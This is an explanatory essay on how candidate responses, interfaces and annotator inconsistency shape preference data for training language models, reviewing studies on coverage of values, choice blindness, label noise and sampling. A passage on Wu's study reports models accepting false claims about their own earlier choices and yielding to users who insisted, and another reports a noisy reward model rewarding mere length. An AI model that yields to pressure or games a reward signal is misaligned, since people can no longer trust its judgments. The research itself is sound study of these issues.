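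*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd, 2010) pooled 50 published and unpublished experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of a longer list was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. Results varied widely. Some experiments found strong choice overload, while others found that people did better with more options. An average near zero could mean that list length rarely matters, or that longer lists help in some situations and hurt in others.

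Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman (2015) argued for the latter in *Choice overload*, a meta-analysis of 99 results from 7,202 participants. They found that longer lists caused more overload under four conditions:

- the decision is difficult, for example because time is short or each option has many attributes
- the set is complex, with no option that stands out or with options that differ in ways that are hard to line up
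- people are unsure what they prefer
- people have to settle on a particular option, as opposed to just browsing.

The meta-analysis found a reliable effect after accounting for these conditions. Many of the experiments were designed to produce or prevent overload, so the meta-analysis is better evidence about when overload occurs than about how often shoppers experience it. The experiments were also small, averaging about 100 people each in Scheibehenne's collection. The jam experiment's tenfold difference is striking, but it would be a mistake to expect the same from shortening other lists.

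### When each effect should appear

The evidence is strongest for defaults, which have changed real decisions by large amounts, although publication bias leaves their average effect uncertain. The similarity effect is also well established, and it needs no psychological explanation when options are close substitutes. The attraction and compromise effects are reliable when options are shown in simple tables of numbers, but the attraction effect is often absent with real goods, and in the best evidence from shops it is only one or two percentage points. The evidence is weakest for a general effect of list length, since the average effect is near zero and whether long lists cause overload depends on the conditions.

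All these effects should be larger when the choice is close. Suppose a change to the menu raises an option's Bradley-Terry score by half a point. The option's share rises from 50% to 62% if people were evenly divided, but only from 5% to about 8% if few people wanted it to begin with. A menu can therefore decide many choices between options that people like about equally, but these are also the choices where people lose least by ending up with the other option. Defaults are more worrying because they can be strong enough to move people who do have a preference, as the gap between 42% and 79% in the organ donation experiment suggests.

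People should be easier to influence when goods are unfamiliar, because they have less experience to go on and more reason to treat the menu as information. The wine buyers fit this, and so do the taxpayers who already had plans for their refunds. But familiarity may not be enough to prevent such influence. In *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, Liu and Trueblood tested the common view that context effects arise because people construct preferences, and so should vanish once preferences are stable. They found that the effects could persist after people had formed stable preferences through experience. If so, a context effect doesn't prove that a person had no preference beforehand.

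Attributes that are hard to weigh against each other should also increase the influence of defaults and long lists, because people then have more reason to take advice or give up. Decoys require main options that are hard to compare with each other and a decoy that is easy to compare with one of them. Describing each beer with two numbers meets both conditions. Ordinary prose seldom does, because a message has no score for warmth or tact. A clumsy draft is therefore unlikely to work as a decoy for a better one. A label that marks one draft as recommended is closer to a default, and people can follow it without comparing the drafts.

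## Whether AI-generated options include what people want

Suppose the woman declining the wedding invitation is religious and wants to tell her cousin that she will pray for the couple. None of the chatbot's three drafts mentions prayer, so she picks B, and her click looks the same as one from someone who finds talk of prayer embarrassing. Researchers who study decoys and defaults already know what the options are, whereas a chatbot may never offer the kind of option a person wants.

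Coverage is how fully a set of options includes the kinds that different people want. If one kind is missing, the data can't show that anyone prefers it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that annotators can't select a viewpoint missing from the candidate responses. Collecting more comparisons among the same kinds of response doesn't help. If religious annotators see four secular condolence messages and mostly pick the shortest, the developer learns only that they like short messages. If the developer added a religious message, annotators could still reject it, and the developer would learn whether most did.

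### What people chose and what models wrote

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares what people in five countries prefer with what language models write. The researchers, most of them at Meta, put together 60 everyday requests, such as one for a funny wedding toast to a groom the speaker used to date. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the requests and, for each one, picked the answer they liked best from four short ones.

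The researchers selected three of the four answers by hand, but Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote them all. One was its default answer. The other three came from asking it for different perspectives on a particular value, and the researchers kept one answer from each end of the range and a balanced one. About 70% of the sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

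- traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) versus secular-rational values (reason, individual choice, acceptance of social change)
- survival values (economic and physical security) versus self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if it was balanced and 0 if it was traditional or survival, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Someone who picked two traditional answers, three balanced ones and one secular one would score 0.42. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had many people towards each end. The countries differed little from each other, perhaps because requests for travel tips don't involve the questions about God and abortion that separate countries in the World Values Survey.

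The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. To measure how well the models matched people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models. These percentages don't measure how often a model would have correctly predicted an individual choice.

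The language of the request made some difference. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. A small Llama model's English introduction to a paper on Wikipedia praised civic engagement and inclusivity, while its Hindi version emphasised free access and saving time.

The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default answer, which was the most popular option by far. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so many people were evidently content with what a model writes by default. Leaving those choices out also means that some people's scores are based on very few choices. If the sets were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American saw about seven on each and picked something other than the default in about three. An average of three choices varies much more by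 chance than the models' scores, which average far more answers, so some of the apparent diversity among people is probably noise.

Noise alone wouldn't explain why most people were near the middle and nearly all the models were to one side. When Zhang and colleagues counted the default answers, people's choices leaned towards self-expression, as the models' did, but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. The evidence of a mismatch is therefore stronger for traditional values than for self-expression. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

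### Why more randomness doesn't help

A model that leans one way on average could still occasionally produce a different kind of answer, and an annotator needs only one such answer in the set to be able to choose it. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at sets of four answers, usually the most that annotators see at once. Their summary is that 60 to 80% of sets had no traditional answer or no survival-oriented answer. Their averages across models are worse than that for traditional values, which were missing from 85% of sets. Survival values were missing from 70%.

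Developers normally draw the candidate answers independently, so the first has no effect on the second. Suppose a model responds to "I'm struggling with a loss" with a spiritual message 10% of the time and a secular one otherwise. The chance that four answers are all secular is 0.9⁴, or 66%. An annotator would need to read 22 answers for a 90% chance of seeing a spiritual one.

Zhang and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, didn't consistently widen the range of values in its answers. They tried temperatures from zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word, to one, where it picks each word with the probability it has calculated. If one word has a 90% chance and another 10% at a temperature of one, a temperature of two would change that to 75% and 25%, but both words may lead into a secular message.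 When asked at a temperature of one to chat with someone who was procrastinating, GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked in each what was on the person's mind.

Drawing candidates from several models doesn't help much if the models all tend to produce similar ones. Zhang and colleagues call it an algorithmic monoculture when many models produce the same outcomes even though different companies built them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests.

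### Asking for four answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' solution is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They prompt a model once to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" instead of asking it the same question four times. The model writes the answers one after another, so each answer depends on the ones before it. If the first two condolence messages are secular, the instruction to be diverse makes the third more likely to be spiritual.

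The procrastinator now got answers with four different attitudes. One suggested the mind might need a break, another recommended starting the task for just five minutes, and another said life isn't all about productivity. Across the everyday requests, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt mentions neither dimension, so the models could evidently write such answers already but seldom did without that prompt.

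The next experiment tested whether better coverage lets a model learn preferences it would otherwise miss. Zhang and colleagues took requests from PRISM, an earlier collection of conversations about values, and prepared three sets of candidates for each request. They sampled one set independently from a single model, another independently from 21 models, and the third from a single model using negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers the same kind of answer, such as the most traditional one available.

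They then trained two Llama models on these choices in four ways. The simplest was to put ten of the chosen answers into the prompt as examples. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the chosen answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected answers, and makes the chosen ones more likely relative to them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works much like RLHF, with a judge scoring groups of the model's new answers, and favours those above the group's average. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a result of about 50% means that training changed nothing. These are the results when the goal was to make the smaller Llama model more traditional:

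| Method | One model, independent draws | 21 models, independent draws | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 49% | 51% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 56% | 70% |
| DPO | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| GRPO | 51% | 58% | 83% |

The training achieved nothing when the answers were drawn independently from one model, even though the simulated annotator had a completely firm preference for traditional answers. It had to choose among four similar answers, and the most traditional was often only trivially more so than the others. Drawing answers from 21 models helped a little, but much less than asking one model for varied answers.

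Negatively correlated sampling did best in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. The exception was an attempt to make the smaller model more survival-oriented with examples in the prompt. The gains were smallest for secular-rational values, where fine-tuned models won 55% to 70% of comparisons. The experiment shows that a developer's choice of candidates can prevent annotators from expressing a clear preference.

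### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose among four answers, first to prepared prompts and then to prompts they wrote themselves. In the first round, three of the answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was the default. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

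The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. By contrast, OpenAI had screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement with its researchers.

The annotators don't fully represent their countries. Subsets totalling 2,215 people roughly match national targets for age, sex and ethnicity, but not for education or politics. All annotators had to read instructions in English, and many of those over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. Llama also wrote the prepared requests and was instructed to avoid politics, physical health and human rights, so people could express preferences on those subjects only if they brought them up themselves.

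In an outside test, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a Llama model on Community Alignment and compared its answers with independent measures of national culture. After training, the answers were moderately closer to India's profile but no closer to Brazil's. Matching national profiles isn't quite what the dataset is for, since Zhang and colleagues had found that preferences differ mostly within countries.

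Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset from existing survey answers by 2,000 people in 20 countries. They had language models turn each person's answers into a dilemma with one response that fits the person's stated values and one that doesn't. Training on these data improved the match in all five countries they tested, by 16% in Japan and 28% in India. But the models trained for different countries preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, so covering people's differences in the data is not enough if training removes most of them.

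### Deciding which differences count

A model still writes the options in Community Alignment. Negatively correlated sampling brings out answers that the model can write but usually doesn't, but it can't supply ones the model would never write. Even with this sampling, 40% of sets had no traditional answer and 47% had no survival-oriented one. A religious annotator may also reject a religious message because it is clumsy, in which case she would appear in the data to prefer secular ones. Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller study with about 200 people in each country, who could describe their own answer if none of the options suited them. Letting people do this checks coverage better than any choice from a fixed set, but it takes more of their time.

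The results also depend on GPT-4o as a judge. It agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91% of the time on the survey answers and 78 to 86% in the training experiment. Zhang and colleagues argue that such errors don't undermine the training result, because the same judge chose the answers and assessed the trained models. If a model trained on the judge's choices still scores badly with that judge, the problem must be the candidate answers. This is a good defence of the finding that training failed when candidates were drawn independently. Where training succeeded, the result shows only that the models learned to give answers GPT-4o favours, and people might judge differently what sounds traditional.

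The judge's instructions associate survival values with economic security, but also with low trust and low tolerance. Someone who wants cheap, practical travel advice therefore gets the same label as someone who distrusts foreigners. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the new method is weaker than their evidence against the old one. They also don't claim that their two dimensions capture everything people care about. A person might care more about whether an answer is funny or gets to the point.

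Whoever decides which differences deserve a place among four answers has a form of agenda power. Wu and Bodhwani point out that many different answers may still leave out the views people actually hold. They want developers to say whose views they are trying to cover, and to check with those people. They also note that a narrow range of answers can be right if the people concerned mostly agree. In that case, a prompt that always demands diverse values would fill places with answers that nobody wants.

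### Narrow choices in everyday use

Poor coverage would matter less in everyday use if assistants tended to pick out what is unusual about each person. *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents, which are language models that choose on a person's behalf. For each of 1,000 American Facebook users, GPT-4o chose 50 times between two pages that the user already followed. A generic agent was given no information about the user, while a personalised agent was given the user's age and sex, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The study compared the agents' choices with random picks from the same pairs.

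Both agents favoured popular pages, which made users' selections slightly less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one. But the personalised agent reduced the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. If most of an agent's information about a woman concerns her children, it may keep choosing family pages and leave out the heavy metal bands she also likes.

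Random picks aren't a person's own decisions, so a second study had 348 people choose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. The generic agent's choices were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than theirs. The personalised agent's choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, but less diverse. The claim in the paper's subtitle that AI agents reduce distinctiveness therefore fits generic agents better than personalised ones.

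Some participants saw the catalogue in an order that ChatGPT had chosen, which made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. They could see all 150 items whatever the order. An assistant that suggests only five films leaves out the other 145, and that could matter much more than the order in which it lists films.

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) reports how GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 answered 2,070 questions in March 2025. The questions reflected different kinds of consumer, such as bargain hunters and environmentalists. Even so, the brand or place that each model suggested most often in a category was among its top five suggestions in 70 to 76% of answers on average. GPT-4o included Samsung in 97% of its answers about smartphones, though a list of five still has room for four other brands. Gemini's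 suggestions for a weekend getaway are more significant, because the ten most frequent were all American cities. The researchers were in Sweden, but they asked in English and didn't say where they were.

Asking the same question again can bring up different options. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) submitted 117 real shopping questions three times each to current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Of all the products named in either of two ChatGPT answers to the same question, only 18% appeared in both, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. The two audits are compatible if a few famous names recur while the rest of the list changes, though they also tested different models and questions.

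A model may have information about an option it leaves out. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) finds that brands absent from answers to a plain request for a category can appear more often when users describe what they need. The tool brand Craftsman and the outdoor clothing company L.L.Bean came up readily once a request mentioned what was distinctive about them. Smaller firms may not benefit in the same way. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), an audit of more than 37,000 runs, finds that models readily recommend well-known brands and hardly ever recommend obscure ones.

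## Whether annotators' comparisons express stable preferences

An annotator's pick is a poor guide to her preferences if she would choose differently next week, even when the candidate responses include the kind she likes. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same survey questions at different times barely correlated on several political issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Unlike constructed preferences, which draw on things a person cares about, non-attitudes express no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that training data contain both, and that developers should find out how much of each they have before deciding how to combine people's judgments.

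### Scoring the same reply twice

Developers rarely show an annotator the same response twice, so few datasets can be used to check whether annotators' preferences are stable. PRISM is an exception. For that dataset, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own messages to chatbots and scored up to four replies at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a number from 1 to 100, which they couldn't see. In another dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100.

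Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical prompts scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences between an annotator's paired scores. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of her pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

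The 56.4% is hard to reconcile with the 20%, and it probably comes from a much larger set of pairs. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 pairs in PRISM and find 55% of them inconsistent. They matched pairs by prompt, so a pair can consist of two different replies to one message, which a person with firm preferences should score differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical replies. The median therefore doesn't measure the share of judgments an annotator would reverse.

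In 44 of those 65 pairs, the same model had also written both replies. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these exact repeats into four types:

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A reply to "Hello" that offers help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that repeats the user's message word for word | 47 and 1 |
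| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

They reason that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about, whereas a neutral answer about a controversial figure can seem either balanced or evasive. An annotator who gives a score of 47 to a reply that only repeats the question probably didn't read the reply.

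The sorting depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They relied partly on the content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They also started from pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases can't show how common any of the four types is.

The slider may explain some of the differences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attributes the one at 50 to people who didn't move the slider. The greeting's score of 50 may therefore not be a judgment. Some of the repeats may also have come from a single occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model, which could turn out identical. The remark about insurrection may be such a case, since few people would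 type it twice.

These are also scores, whereas most training uses comparisons. An annotator who scores generously in the morning and strictly in the afternoon could still rank any two replies the same way both times. The students in Ariely and colleagues' experiments ranked two wines consistently even though an irrelevant number had shifted how much they would pay for both.

### The same request in other words

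Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues relied on seven pairs of similar requests. In four of the pairs, they considered one request more harmful than the other. For example, asking what personal details a school keeps about its pupils is more invasive than asking how it records grades. A careful annotator may well score those requests 15 points apart, so the 36% figure overstates how often people contradicted themselves.

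The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the two versions in each pair equivalent. People scored the two versions more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. But annotators on average also rated the first version 15 points higher, so the two wordings may not have meant exactly the same thing to them. Two requests about how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws are better evidence because their average scores were almost equal, at 48 and 49. Even so, 22% of people scored them more than 30 points apart.

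Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the group's verdict. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied within random sets of her scores. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They also simulated panels of five, with 50 as the dividing line for harm, and report that removing the less consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

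An annotator can rate as unsteady on this measure without contradicting herself. If she thinks some questions about self-harm are dangerous and others sensible, her scores within that theme will vary widely because she notices the details. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that 17 verdicts flipped when only the steadier half of annotators judged, and 11 when only the other half did. Choosing annotators by steadiness therefore affects the result, but the experiment doesn't show which half is right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

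### Noise and inattention

Many developers would reply that noise averages out over thousands of judgments. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbots' answers, supports this for groups. When its researchers repeatedly split people's comparisons into random halves, the halves gave almost the same overall preferences, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors aren't purely random, because the less steady annotators in PluriHarms tended to be more lenient. Splitting the data wouldn't reveal this bias, because both halves would share it.

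They accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that may be worth training on. But they object that a standard model of noise treats her the same as someone who has no preference or who reacts to the wording.

Inattention is a simpler explanation for the inconsistencies, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that they persisted among people who had passed attention checks and varied with the content and wording of the prompts. Age, education, income and politics hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. These findings are evidence that the problem isn't caused by a few careless people. However, a normally careful annotator can lose concentration on one item in fifty, and a few attention checks would probably miss that. Shorter sessions could reduce such lapses, but not the inconsistency that arises when annotators have no preference, for example about greetings.

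### Comparing the same pair again

More direct evidence comes from people who judged the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer in each pair with access to personal information about the participant and the other without it. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

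To see how firm a preference that implies, suppose a person picks her favourite with probability p each time. The chance that she picks the same answer twice is

p² + (1 - p)²

If p is 80%, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. By this estimate, people picked the answer they generally preferred four times in five. That is well above chance, but a developer who collects one judgment per pair would still record the wrong favourite for about one pair in five. The calculation assumes that people were equally sure about every pair, and it ignores the option to answer "about the same", which some people may have switched to.

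People repeated 74% of their picks when they had first called an answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, this difference could be chance, but it led the researchers to train their own model only on the stronger preferences. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, by contrast, students felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about their other choices.

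*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years. Each saw the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. A blind test gives stronger evidence, because it is easy to agree with your own words. Participants chose among four answers at a time without knowing which model wrote each one. They picked a model without PRISM training 22% of the time, the same model trained on everybody's old PRISM scores 28.5% of the time, and a version also adapted to their own scores 31.8% of the time.

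Training on the old scores produced an advantage that lasted two years, which suggests the scores weren't pure noise. But part of that advantage came from the trained models writing longer answers, which people tended to prefer. Adapting the model to each person added little, so the scores mostly captured tastes that participants shared. People's individual judgments were less reliable. When they both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the two methods gave the same favourite 69% of the time.

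### Defending the answer they rejected

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option one chose has been swapped for another. In the original experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) tested whether 50 paid online workers would notice when an answer they had rejected was presented as their choice. Each worker compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the picks, a new page showed one answer alone and asked the worker to justify choosing it. On four of these ten pages, it was the rejected answer, shown under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went undetected.

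One participant picked an answer explaining how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

Calling the swaps "undetected" overstates what people missed, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written justification objected to it. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out late, or assumed the website had made a mistake and carried on.

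The justifications are more informative than the 91%. In 42 cases (21%), people drew on the substituted answer, as the participant with the Lucifer question did. In 69 cases (34.5%), their reasons matched the answer they had originally picked, which was no longer on the screen. Another 71 justifications were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Excluding objections, 62% of the traceable justifications fitted the original pick. Language models first sorted the justifications and Wu reports manual checks, but some reasons could fit either answer.

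This suggests that many annotators remember their pick poorly or aren't much attached to it. It doesn't show that the pick was arbitrary, because the swap happened afterwards. A diner can choose a wine for good reasons and fail to notice when the waiter brings a different bottle. If people had picked at random and then made up reasons from the answer in front of them, their reasons should seldom have matched the answer they could no longer see. But some may have remembered a detail of that answer that hadn't influenced their choice.

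Participants also had little reason to be attached to the answers they chose. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance. An ordinary annotation system saves the original choice without swapping it, so 91% is not an error rate for training data. Whether a swap changes people's later choices, as it did with faces, is a separate question.

Using language models as judges doesn't solve the problem. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other answer. Nine of them accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials when the conversation still contained their earlier reasoning. When it contained only their choice, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false report 52% of the time. Most models also gave way when a user correctly stated their choice but insisted that the other answer was much better.

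### How many wrong labels a reward model can absorb

In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset, after reversing some of the labels at random. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller of two models and 33% for the larger. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

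The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain the difference. Suppose people pick A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of one point between their scores. If a developer's records reverse 10% of the picks at random, A wins 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 of the time, or 68%, and the gap shrinks to 0.78. With 30% reversed, A wins 59% and the gap is 0.37. A keeps the higher score as long as fewer than half the picks are reversed, so a test of accuracy gives the same result as before.

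A developer who monitors accuracy could therefore miss the damage. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The model trained with half the labels reversed had learned little except to give longer answers higher scores, and its choices were no better than chance. Yet its scores for the chosen answers kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

Reversing the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those in the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The three-day retest suggests that annotators are least consistent on close pairs. If so, random reversals may understate the effect of their mistakes.

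Still, the experiment doesn't show how bad real training data are. The dataset contained an unknown share of errors before Wu's reversals, so the 16% and 33% can't be compared directly with the retest's estimate of one wrong pick in five. Both reward models were small by commercial standards, and the larger one was more robust.

### Training people to fit the formula

When people's answers don't fit an algorithm's assumptions, a developer can change the assumptions or try to change how people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested the second approach. Participants watched a vehicle cross a grid, where each step subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the destination added 50. They then chose which of two short paths they preferred. One path might pick up a coin while heading away from the destination,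 while the other headed straight towards it. Someone who counts the points earned along each path would prefer the first, but someone who judges the quality of the decisions would prefer the second. If the algorithm assumes people are using one of these rules when they are using the other, it may learn the wrong goals.

The researchers tried to push people towards each rule in three ways. Showing the relevant numbers beside each path worked for both rules, and so did teaching people to calculate them. Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards counting points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a reworded question moved people significantly towards a rule the researchers hadn't intended. The teaching and wording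 experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are changing how people express their values, not the values themselves. That is easy to accept in this experiment because they told participants what every step and coin was worth, and could check what an algorithm learned against those values. Successful training didn't guarantee a better result. People trained to count points did so, but algorithms that learned from their answers did worse than those that learned from untrained people.

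Chatbot answers have no official score to check an annotator's choices against. If she knows what she values, training her in how the algorithm will interpret her choices may help her communicate it. If she has no settled view, the training gives her a rule, and her choices then express the trainer's preference. That may suit a developer who wants annotators to stand in for its designers, the role Coyne calls extension, but the developer couldn't honestly present the results as what the public wants. Training could make her more consistent in either case, so consistency alone can't show whose preference she is expressing.

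### Checks a developer can run

The cheapest way to check whether annotators' preferences are stable is to repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough only to identify extreme cases. An annotator who gives the same answer 68% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 10 to 17 of 20 repeats. Pooling all annotators' repeats gives a more precise estimate of how consistently they answer each kind of question.

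Rewording an item tests whether people respond to its meaning, but it is hard to write two equivalent versions, as the reactor requests showed. Asking whether a response is "accurate and complete" instead of "accurate" adds a second criterion, so an annotator could reasonably answer differently.

Swapping the order of two responses tests whether position affects people's judgments, and the effect can be small. When participants in Kirk and colleagues' study ranked four models, the model in each screen position was ranked first between 23% and 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if position had no effect. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses for similarity, then later rated some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point on a five-point scale, so people can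 be very consistent when the question is clear, though these annotators were rating similarity rather than stating a preference.

None of these checks detects annotators who consistently interpret the same word differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they interpret the instructions, and asking about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately.

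Developers can also let people say that they have no preference, which Lambert's eight-point slider didn't allow. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants answered "about the same" in 18% of the retained judgments, even though the researchers had selected pairs of responses that differed substantially. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of responses. In 63% of the cases where two of them disagreed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a response. If they had been forced to choose, some of those cases would have looked like agreement and others like a conflict of taste, partly by chance. A developer can count a tie as half a win for each response, which brings the two responses' scores closer. But "equally good" and "can't tell" need separate buttons, because only the first is a judgment about the responses.

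## How the responses chosen for comparison change the trained model

Even if every annotator has stable preferences and reports them honestly, a developer could end up with different models depending on which responses the annotators compared. The sampling distribution describes how often each possible response comes up for comparison. It often depends on what a model tends to write, so it can affect the result even if nobody chose it deliberately.

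### When the choice of comparisons doesn't matter

If the Bradley-Terry model is true, the choice of which responses to compare doesn't distort the scores. Suppose drafts A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0. A developer who had compared only A with B and B with C could add the two one-point gaps and correctly predict that people will pick A over C 88% of the time. Comparing A with C a thousand times would make the estimated scores more precise, but they would converge to the same values.

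Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when such scores exist, fitting the formula recovers people's preferences between the responses they compared. When no scores fit, the formula gives a compromise that minimises the average mismatch between its predictions and people's choices. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so a developer who collects more comparisons of one pair pulls the scores towards that pair's result and makes them fit the other pairs less well.

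*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how strict this condition is for DPO, which learns directly from chosen and rejected answers. Even with unlimited data, DPO's ideal solution is the same under every sampling distribution only if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly true, which Chen and colleagues think it almost never is.

### Three drafts and two possible winners

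Most of their paper concerns a related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), because its ideal solution has a simple formula:

π* ∝ π_ref · softmax(βPμ)

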